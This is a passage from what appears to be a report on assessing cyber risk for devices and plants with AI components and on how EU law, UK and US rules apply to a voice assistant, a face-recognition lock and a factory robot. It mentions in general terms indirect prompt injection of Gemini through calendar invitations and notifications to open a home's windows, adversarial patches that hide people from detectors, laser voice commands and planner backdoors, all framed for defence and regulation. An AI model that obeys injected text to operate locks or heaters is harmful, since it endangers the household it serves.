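Halving any of the four probabilities has the same effect, so the owner can choose whichever is cheapest to halve. That might mean separating the office network from the plant instead of retraining the detector. An assessor could estimate the third probability from experiments on evading detectors, but the first depends on how often intruders try, and there is little evidence about that.

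### When steps share a cause

Multiplying these averages assumes that the four steps are independent, which is wrong if they share a cause. Suppose the assessor estimated the limit's 5 per cent failure rate across all intrusions. Suppose also that every failure happens because the intruder has taken over an engineer's workstation, which can both change the limit and falsify the readings convincingly. The intruder then succeeds at all three remaining steps in 5 per cent of intrusions, so the yearly probability is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. This is two and a half times the original result, although none of the four averages has changed. The last row should have used 0.125, the failure rate among intrusions that had already got past the detector.

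A shared cause can also make the result too high. Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs*, applied the method to a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. They found 15 paths to one communications module and, by treating the paths as independent, calculated a 28 per cent chance that an attacker would reach it. But every path ends with the same flaw in the module, which has only a 4.1 per cent chance of being exploited. If that flaw can't be exploited, all 15 paths fail, so the combined probability can't exceed 4.1 per cent, and the calculated figure is almost seven times that limit.

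The 4.1 per cent comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a known flaw somewhere in the world, not how likely an attempt on a particular plant is to succeed. Miranda and colleagues also ignored installed patches, which makes the plant look weaker than it may be. On the other hand, they effectively left out 2,726 of 3,558 known flaws because their rules could not classify them.

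Their findings about which paths exist are more useful than the percentages. When they removed the flaw from the outer firewall, no path remained from outside to the plant's controllers. When they misconfigured the inner firewall, an attacker who had passed the outer one could reach the controllers.

A safeguard can give an attacker a new path. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) combines an attack graph with a fault tree, which shows how smaller faults lead to a major failure, and an event tree, which shows the safety responses to a fault. In a simulated chemical plant with virtual office and control networks, the attack graph and fault tree alone showed no way for an attacker to cause the critical failure, but adding the safety responses revealed one. A response such as switching a controller to maintenance mode or connecting diagnostic equipment can expose a computer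 that is normally out of reach.

In the dosing example, an intruder might trigger the hard-wired limit and wait for a technician to connect a laptop to the pump. Podder and colleagues carried out every step of their attack path on the test system. Their method shows that such a path exists but doesn't estimate its probability.

### What a simulation adds

An attack graph can show that an intruder is able to control the dosing pump, but not how many people would drink the water. Suppose the water passes through a well-mixed tank that holds two hours' flow. It normally contains 1 milligram of chlorine per litre, and the intruder raises the level in the incoming water to 9. After t hours, the concentration leaving the tank is

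C(t) = 9 − 8·e^(−t/2).

The water in the tank passes 4 milligrams per litre after about 56 minutes. At night, when the flow is half as large, the same pump setting produces 18 milligrams per litre in the incoming water. The tank then takes four hours to refill, but its water passes 4 milligrams per litre after 47 minutes and eventually becomes twice as concentrated as it would during the day. A single estimate of the impact would miss this difference. The assessor also needs to know when staff test the water and how long it takes to reach customers.

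Semertzis, Subramaniam Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of Cyber Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems using Attack Graphs*, joined an attack graph to a simulated power grid with 27 substations. The graph uses the known flaws in substation equipment and the attacker's skill to estimate T, the average number of days needed to take control of the target. The likelihood of success is

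likelihood = D / (T + D),

where D is the average number of days before the defender detects the intruder. The team, most of whom work at Delft University of Technology, set D at 14. The simulation then calculates the loss of supply, changes in voltage and frequency, and the number of disconnected lines. The researchers multiply the likelihood by the combined impact and by a factor for how hard it would be to restore power.

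The team ran 248 simulations of an attacker disconnecting one substation, covering every order in which its circuit breakers could be opened. Substation 15 had the highest risk score, 61.7, but only for two of its six possible orders; the other four scored below 2. Substation 12 scored 45.4 whatever the order. An attacker who chose the order at random would average below 22 at substation 15, so the team sensibly considers substation 12 more critical.

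In another scenario, a coordinated attack on two substations caused a blackout that removed 80 per cent of the grid's generating capacity. The last generators disconnected less than 25 seconds after the first manipulation. The simulation assumes operators do nothing to limit the damage, which is reasonable over 25 seconds but would exaggerate the harm from an overdose that develops over an hour.

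The scores depend heavily on the detection time. If the defender needed two days on average to detect the attack instead of 14, the highest score for substation 15 would fall from 61.7 to about 15. The formula is exact if the attack's daily chance of finishing and the defender's daily chance of detecting it both stay constant over time. With T at 15 and D at 14, it gives the attacker a 48 per cent chance of success. But if the attack always took 15 days and detection always took 14, the attacker would never succeed.

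*Exploring the Cyber-Physical Threat Landscape of Water Systems* (Moraitis, Sakki and colleagues, 2023) stress-tested a model of a medium-sized city's water network. Simulated attackers, from amateurs to state-backed groups, first looked for weak sensors, actuators and controllers. The successful attacks determined the mix of targets and methods in 2,000 scenarios, each with its own starting time, duration and pattern of water demand. A hydraulic program then calculated the effect on supply over a simulated week.

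The team repeated the test after the imaginary utility had banned remote-control software and replaced most wireless connections with cables.

| Result across the scenarios | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Demand not met, average | 5% | 4% |
| Demand not met, worst scenario | 57% | 58% |
| Customers affected, average | 31% | 28% |
| Customers affected, level exceeded in 5% of scenarios | 86% | 61% |

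The changes made widespread disruption less common but did not reduce the worst case. For that, the utility might need a larger tank or another physical measure, which Moraitis and colleagues suggest testing in the same way. The attack probabilities are shares of the simulated attackers' actions, so an owner can't read them as yearly rates. The results also measure only water supply, so a plant worried about an overdose would need to add a model of its treatment process.

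Neither simulation includes a learned detector that an attacker could fool. An assessor could add one by running the false readings through the plant's actual detector and recording when, if ever, it raises an alarm. The simulation could then calculate the damage done by that time.

### Starting from the damage

Failure-mode analysis takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail, what would happen and what could cause the failure. Amro, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2022), in *Assessing Cyber Risk in Cyber-Physical Systems Using the ATT&CK Framework*, adapted it to cyberattacks and tried it on an autonomous passenger ferry. They took the possible causes from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. A program matches the techniques to each component and calculates

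risk = likelihood × impact × detectability,

where a component with better protection gets a lower value for detectability. The likelihood comes from a standard score for how easy a technique is to use. The program estimates the operational impact from a component's position in a graph of the system's connections, while experts rate safety and financial damage. Their ratings are essential, because a dosing pump at the edge of a network could have a low operational score and still poison people.

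In *Evaluation of a Cyber Risk Assessment Approach for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Amro and Gkioulos (2023) had six experts apply the method, three to the ferry and three to an electrical substation. Each spent three to four hours on it. Most felt that some of the results made sense and others did not, and some experts had trouble putting a number on safety damage. Other experts, using a simpler diagram-based method, identified wrongdoing by employees, which the new method doesn't cover. Only one group applied each method to each system, so the study can't show whether a second group would have reached the same results.

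The method uses ATT&CK's lists of attack techniques for business computers, mobile devices and industrial control systems. These lists include sending false readings, but they don't cover whether a learned detector will accept those readings. An assessor could add ATLAS's attacks on models but would still have to estimate how well they work on the particular model.

Under IEC 62443-3-2, an international standard published in 2020, the assessor also starts with the worst harm a cyberattack could do if the plant had no protection, often by reusing an existing safety study. The assessor then divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If the risk to a zone is higher than the owner will tolerate, the assessor examines it in more detail.

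Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is meant to protect against casual or accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means. Level 3 is meant to protect against attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 against similar attackers with extensive resources.

The standard has no specific procedure for a model that can be misled. In the dosing example, secure zones would make it harder for an intruder to get in and alter the readings, and a separate safety zone would help keep the hard-wired limit independent. Neither would change the 80 per cent chance that the detector accepts a false reading once the intruder can send one. Zones give even less protection against a printed patch, because it reaches a factory camera as light rather than through the network. An assessor who thinks of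 such attacks can still list them as threats.

### Simulating attacks on systems with AI components

Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, include attacks that mislead a model directly. They divide a system into blocks, some containing AI, and arrange them in levels. Each block has a probability that an attack will start there and a probability that its defences will fail. A Monte Carlo simulation follows the attack from block to block and randomly samples a loss for the blocks the attack reaches.

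For an AI block, the failure probability can come from a curve of how a model's accuracy falls as attacks become stronger. In the team's example, a model that recognises handwritten digits is 87 per cent accurate under an attack of strength 0.06, and 93 per cent with any of three defences. The probability that protection fails is therefore 13 per cent without a defence and 7 per cent with one.

This is a practical way to use laboratory results, but accuracy is only a rough substitute for the chance that an attack succeeds. The 7 per cent includes digits that the model would have misread anyway. It also applies only to an attack of strength 0.06, and a stronger attack might work better. For a water plant, the assessor would need a curve based on false readings that the plant could produce.

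The framework also simulates the attacker's choice of target. If a competitor's system offers more gain for the same effort, the attacker chooses that system instead. This accounts for the likelihood of an attempted attack, which FRAME leaves out, but the assessor has to guess what the attacker wants and knows.

Camacho and colleagues applied the framework to the owner of a fleet of self-driving rental vehicles with a security budget of 3,400 euros. With only basic insurance, the owner had a 5 per cent chance of losing more than 1.32 million euros in a year. Adding a module that makes the models more robust and a system that manages patches and detects intrusions reduced the 1.32 million euro figure to 59,520 euros. The three best combinations of defences all included the robustness module.

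That is a large improvement for a package costing 2,300 euros, but it depends on the team's assumptions about how well each defence works. The best combination stayed the same when they varied the owner's aversion to risk, but that doesn't test those assumptions. The example includes financial losses, equipment damage and downtime but leaves out injuries, even though the framework's general list of impacts includes them and a misled vehicle could hit someone.

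### Data, agreement and cost

| Method | Main data needed | Would two assessors agree? | Does it cover a misled model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph with the extension by Bitton and colleagues | Network map, known flaws and attack rules | On the paths, if they use the same inputs | Yes, up to the wrong output |
| Power-grid simulation by Semertzis and colleagues | Known flaws, detection time and a detailed grid model | If they use the same weights and detection time | No |
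| Water-supply simulation by Moraitis and colleagues | Pipe network, water demand and a security questionnaire | Probably, with enough scenarios and the same settings | No |
| Failure-mode analysis by Amro and Gkioulos | Components, connections and expert ratings | Not tested | Not without adding attacks on models |
| IEC 62443-3-2 | Safety studies, network plan and the owner's risk limits | Depends on the risk scale the owner chooses | Only if the assessor lists it as a threat |
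| Framework by Camacho and colleagues | Attack probabilities, robustness curves and likely losses | Depends on their estimates | Yes |

MulVAL produces the same graph whenever it is given the same facts, so two assessors can more easily find where they disagree. They can check whether a firewall blocks a connection, but they will have more trouble settling whether a detector accepts false readings 40 or 80 per cent of the time, unless someone tests it. The simulations are also repeatable, but repeating them will not expose a wrong assumption.

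The owner of a large plant can probably justify a simulation, especially if engineers already have a model of the process. For a maker of cheap devices, the cost per device depends on sales. A $20,000 assessment would add 20 cents to the price of each door lock if the company sold 100,000, but $20 if it sold 1,000. Camacho and colleagues admit that their framework "demands intensive modelling work", but suggest that companies could share templates for common components.

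The maker of a smart lock doesn't know which networks its customers use, so it can't draw a complete attack graph for each home. It could draw a small one for the lock itself, from a false face or voice command to the movement of the bolt, and test each step on the finished product. It wouldn't need a physical simulation, since the result is simply an open door. When the company updates the recognition model, it could retest the recognition step and keep the rest of the graph, provided the update hasn't changed when the lock asks for a PIN.

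## European Union law applied to a voice assistant, a door lock and a factory robot

Manufacturers can choose freely among these methods today, but European Union (EU) law will soon require a security risk assessment for almost every connected device sold in the EU. The three most important regulations are the AI Act, which covers AI systems; the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network; and the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines with moving parts. Only the AI Act has a binding requirement that names data poisoning and adversarial examples, and that requirement applies only to high-risk systems.

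### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to apply in 2026 and 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Cyber Resilience Act's main application date is still 11 December 2027, the date given in NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024).

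| Duties | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |
| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | 11 September 2026 | Unchanged |
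| Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers' other duties | 11 December 2027 | Unchanged |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also changed which AI systems count as high-risk. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. AI used only for convenience, automation or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An independent assessment also no longer counts toward high-risk status if the product needs it solely because of other risks, such as radio interference.

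Products already on sale get a further exemption. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A device first sold in 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2035 without meeting them. It is unclear whether replacing the recognition model in a software update would count as a significant change.

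### What manufacturers have to do

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life. This includes estimating the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, testing the system against metrics chosen in advance, and judging whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's page *Article 15* lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against. The binding text requires measures against them "where appropriate" and doesn't prescribe a particular test or an acceptable attack success rate.

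Article 15 of the AI Act defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model err. Using a laser to send voice commands to a microphone falls outside that definition, because the speech model transcribes the command correctly. But Article 15 also covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities, which should include the laser attack.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies whether or not a product is high-risk. Under the Act, manufacturers must assess a product's cybersecurity risks, including those to users' health and safety, and keep the assessment up to date. They must also sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect commands and data from manipulation, limit the damage an incident can do, and test security regularly.

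Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. These rules suit a language model in the cloud better than a microphone that responds to light, because the microphone's flaw is in its hardware. If no update can deal with a serious hardware flaw, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product.

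The reporting duty already applies, including to older products. If a speaker manufacturer learns that criminals are using hostile invitations to open people's shutters, it must send an early warning to the EU's cybersecurity agency and a national response team within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty wouldn't have covered the published experiments on Gemini, because no malicious actor had exploited the flaw.

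A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer must still show accuracy and robustness separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, so a company may struggle to decide which test results belong under which heading.

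### The voice assistant

A smart speaker is almost certainly not high-risk under the AI Act. Its manufacturer sells it for convenience, although an assistant that controls a boiler or a door could endanger someone if it failed. Even if that danger made the assistant a safety component, the speaker would probably not meet the condition that the product must be legally required to undergo independent assessment.

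That condition depends on the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers wireless devices. Manufacturers can always assess health and safety themselves under the directive. They may need an independent body to assess other requirements, such as efficient use of radio frequencies or the protection of networks and personal data, if they haven't fully applied the relevant standards. After the Omnibus, an independent assessment required only for those other requirements no longer makes AI high-risk.

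An earlier Commission document classed AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. More recently, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) concluded that many smart home appliances would not meet all the conditions for high-risk classification. The law firm William Fry, in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, interprets the draft the same way for appliances meant for comfort, convenience or efficiency.

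The Cyber Resilience Act classifies "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" as important products of class I. The manufacturer may assess such a product itself if it fully applies a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU's Official Journal lists as a way to meet the law. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must take part in the assessment. An EU cybersecurity certificate can replace the assessment involving the notified body.

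*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the technical descriptions of these classes. A smart speaker clearly fits one of them. The classification of Gemini's phone app, which the researchers used to operate an apartment, is less clear, because a product's class depends on its core function and the app does many things besides controlling a home.

The manufacturer must test the speaker's security in light of the risk assessment, although nobody has an explicit duty to test the finished speaker for adversarial attacks. After the published attacks on Gemini, the manufacturer could hardly call indirect prompt injection unforeseeable. The testing duty also covers cloud software that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the speaker needs to work. A small company that rents another firm's language model probably has to check that model as a third-party component,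 but how thoroughly is uncertain.

The AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and Gemini very likely qualifies. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to look for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to society or the EU market. An attack that spread between millions of homes might count as a systemic risk, though a single injected command that opens someone's shutters normally would not. Testing the model alone wouldn't show which locks and heaters such an attack could operate.

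### The face-recognition lock

A face-recognition lock is probably not high-risk either. The argument for calling it a safety component is stronger than for a speaker, because it prevents burglary and the amended definition includes risks to property. But if the lock is wireless, the same reasoning about radio equipment applies.

Face recognition can also be high-risk under Annex III, which includes remote biometric identification. The AI Act defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The high-risk category excludes systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) gives the example of verifying someone's identity for access to premises.

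The exclusion for verification doesn't fit a door lock perfectly, because the Act defines verification as comparing one person with one stored identity, and a lock may compare a visitor with every member of a family. Still, the exclusion's purpose seems to cover a resident who walks up to the lock and looks into the camera, because that person is actively involved. A doorbell that names everyone who passes the house is much more likely to be high-risk.

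The Cyber Resilience Act puts smart door locks in class I, along with security cameras and biometric readers. The manufacturer can do its own assessment of the lock only under the same conditions as for the speaker. No binding requirement mentions printed patterns or masks. A manufacturer that ignored such attacks would struggle to explain how it had protected the lock from unauthorised access, but one that tested for them could choose a weak test, such as holding up one photograph.

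### The factory robot

The robot in this example uses a camera and a machine-learning model to stop its arm when a person comes too close, and a language model to plan its work. EU law may apply differently to the two models.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an independent notified body to assess systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". When such a system is built into a machine such as a robot, the notified body assesses only the system, not the whole machine.

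The meaning of "self-evolving" is unclear. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it includes models that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. On this reading, a notified body must assess the person detector. The regulation gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and a detector whose parameters never change after sale does not evolve in this way.

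If the narrower reading is right, a robot manufacturer could apparently assess a fixed, built-in detector itself. A fixed detector sold separately would fall under the category of devices that detect people, where self-assessment is allowed only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. Until the Commission or a court settles the meaning, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body.

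The AI Act classifies the detector as high-risk if the law requires an independent assessment of it. Even then, Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to it directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the Act where sector rules apply instead. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

From 20 January 2027, a robot's control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where these could create a hazard. Since 2019, researchers have published patches that hide people from detectors, so a manufacturer can't easily claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The manufacturer must also consider foreseeable misuse, which could include a worker wearing a patch so that the machine doesn't halt, even though the worker isn't a third party in the ordinary sense.

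The planner decides what the robot should do and does not protect anyone, so it seems to fall outside the category of safety functions that needs a notified body. It would then not be high-risk, although a backdoor in it could lead to an injury. The Machinery Regulation does forbid a self-evolving autonomous machine to act outside its defined task and movement space. That rule could keep an arm away from a worker, but would not stop the arm from putting medicine in a bin it is allowed to reach.

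A networked robot also needs a cybersecurity assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act. Unless its core function is on the list of important or critical products, the robot falls in the default class, and its manufacturer can carry out the assessment itself. Fitting a listed component, such as a security microcontroller, doesn't move the robot into a higher class. A kitchen robot sold as a household appliance usually falls outside the Machinery Regulation.

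| Question | Voice assistant | Face-recognition lock | Factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Detector: depends on "self-evolving"; planner: probably not |
| Cyber Resilience Act class | Important, class I | Important, class I | Default |
| Who assesses conformity? | Manufacturer with a full harmonised standard, otherwise usually a notified body | Same as the assistant | Manufacturer, plus a notified body for the detector on the broad reading |
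| Is an adversarial test compulsory? | Not by name, but security testing is | Not by name, but security testing is | Not by name yet; the control system must withstand foreseeable attacks |

The AI Act's explicit duty is more likely to apply to a water supplier's anomaly detector. Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. If the detector is meant to prevent dangerous failures, its provider will have to comply with Articles 9 and 15 from 2 December 2027, and can assess its own compliance. A model used only to schedule cheaper maintenance would probably be exempt if its failure couldn't endanger anyone.

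### Do the general duties close the gap?

The AI Act's rule on adversarial examples probably won't apply to a home smart speaker, even though researchers rated a hostile invitation that opens a home's windows through Gemini as a critical risk. The Act classifies a product partly by whether another law requires an independent assessment of its safety. That requirement is a poor indicator of which devices an assistant can operate or how easily a stranger can send it text.

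The Cyber Resilience Act arguably covers adversarial attacks in general terms, because it defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which does not exclude a weakness in a model. The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, adds a duty to consider malicious interference that could make a consumer product unsafe. Murphy-O'Connor writes in *European Commission publishes guidelines on General Product Safety Regulation* that the regulation is meant to be a safety net for all non-food consumer goods. Under a new EU directive on product liability, people harmed by defective software in products sold after 9 December 2026 can also claim compensation.

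This reply is mostly convincing about who is legally responsible, but less so about what a manufacturer will test. A company could run thousands of ordinary security checks, find no weak password or open port, and never test how the device handles hostile text in a calendar entry. An authority could challenge the company's risk assessment afterwards, but would have to argue about what counted as adequate.

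The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is also hard to apply to language models. Google doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection, and if every possible injection counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, a strict reading would keep assistants built on them off the market. But the Act ties this requirement to the risk assessment and defines exploitability by practical conditions. A sensible reading would therefore let a manufacturer sell the assistant if known attacks no longer work and new ones can't trigger a dangerous action, though the text doesn't settle the question.

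Classifying home assistants as high-risk would remove some of the doubt, but manufacturers would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management, documentation and monitoring, which would be a considerable burden. Article 15 still wouldn't specify which attacks to test. The Omnibus acknowledges that compliance has already been more burdensome than expected and that most EU companies are small or medium-sized.

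The Cyber Resilience Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for smaller companies and lets micro and small enterprises use simpler technical documents. Sharing tests could reduce costs further. For example, if testing a face-recognition module cost €30,000 and the supplier split the cost of one test equally among the 50 lock manufacturers that buy it, each would pay €600. Each manufacturer would still have to test its own lens, lighting and PIN rules, because these can change the result.

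Adding a specific test to the standard for home assistants would therefore be a better first step than classifying them as high-risk. The test would apply to products that can move something, and wouldn't impose the rest of the AI Act on a speaker that only plays music.

### The missing standards

Harmonised standards will largely determine what these general duties mean in practice. They are voluntary, but a company that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer of a class I speaker or lock will usually need a notified body. EU countries should try to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026.

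ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) was still an interim draft in April 2026. ETSI, a European standards organisation, expected substantial changes before publication, which it planned for the second half of the year. Even after publication, manufacturers can't rely on the presumption of conformity until the Official Journal lists the standard.

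Standards for the AI Act are also late, which was one reason for the postponement. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product-safety laws together. Until separate machinery standards for high-risk AI exist, robot manufacturers can rely on suitable AI Act standards. A manufacturer designing a robot now for sale in 2028 may have to choose the robot's camera before the test requirements are final.

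### What the evidence could change

These standards could require tests on the finished device. A voice assistant's manufacturer would list every source of outside text and every dangerous action, then try to trigger each action from each source. Six sources and five actions would require 30 tests. Testing only calendar invitations would have missed the attack on Gemini through message notifications. The standards should also require ultrasound and laser tests on the microphone.

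A lock's manufacturer should report separate results for photographs, masks and patterned accessories, and state how many tries the lock allows. For a moving robot, the distance matters more than an average success rate. Suppose a vehicle travels at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is

1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5² / (2 × 1) ≈ 1.6 metres.

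A detector that recognises a person wearing an adversarial patch only at 1 metre does so too late, however reliable it is at that distance. Manufacturers should repeat the relevant tests after changing the model.

Authorities could also learn much more from incident reports. The Cyber Resilience Act requires them to describe the general nature of the exploit, but not the model's version, the input that misled it, the actuator that moved or whether a safeguard worked. Adding these details would help assessors estimate the links between attempt and harm. Reports would still miss attacks that nobody notices, and the Act lets users opt out of a device's security logging.

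Under the Machinery Regulation, some autonomous machines must keep data on their safety decisions for a year, which could help investigators distinguish an attack from an ordinary error. However, the regulation requires these records solely to show an authority that the machine complies. If the Commission also allowed anonymised summaries, researchers could start to measure how often safety models fail and why.

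For dangerous actions, a standard could require a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a PIN with a limit on wrong guesses or confirmation on a separate screen. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires measures that limit an incident's impact, so a standard could add this requirement without a new law. Machinery manufacturers must already reduce hazards through design and protective measures before relying on warnings.

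### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK's product-security rules, in force since April 2024, are much narrower. Manufacturers of consumer connected products may not use universal default passwords, must provide a way to report security problems, and must state how long they will supply updates. The rules set no minimum period for updates and do not require testing for adversarial attacks. They would have helped against Mirai, but not against a printed face or a hostile invitation. A separate, voluntary UK code of practice from January 2025 does cover data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

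In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. The label is based on NIST's general criteria for areas such as access control, data protection and updates, and doesn't specifically test whether someone can fool a model. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025. The label doesn't cover industrial control equipment, so it wouldn't help the buyer of a factory robot.

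In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology for plant operators rather than manufacturers. They ask operators to understand AI's specific risks, decide whether a use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe failure. They also encourage operators to ask suppliers where their equipment contains AI. The guidance is not binding, but operators can already write its recommendations into purchase contracts. For example, a plant buying a robot in 2027 could demand a patch test at the robot's stopping distance a year before the EU's new machinery requirements have to apply.
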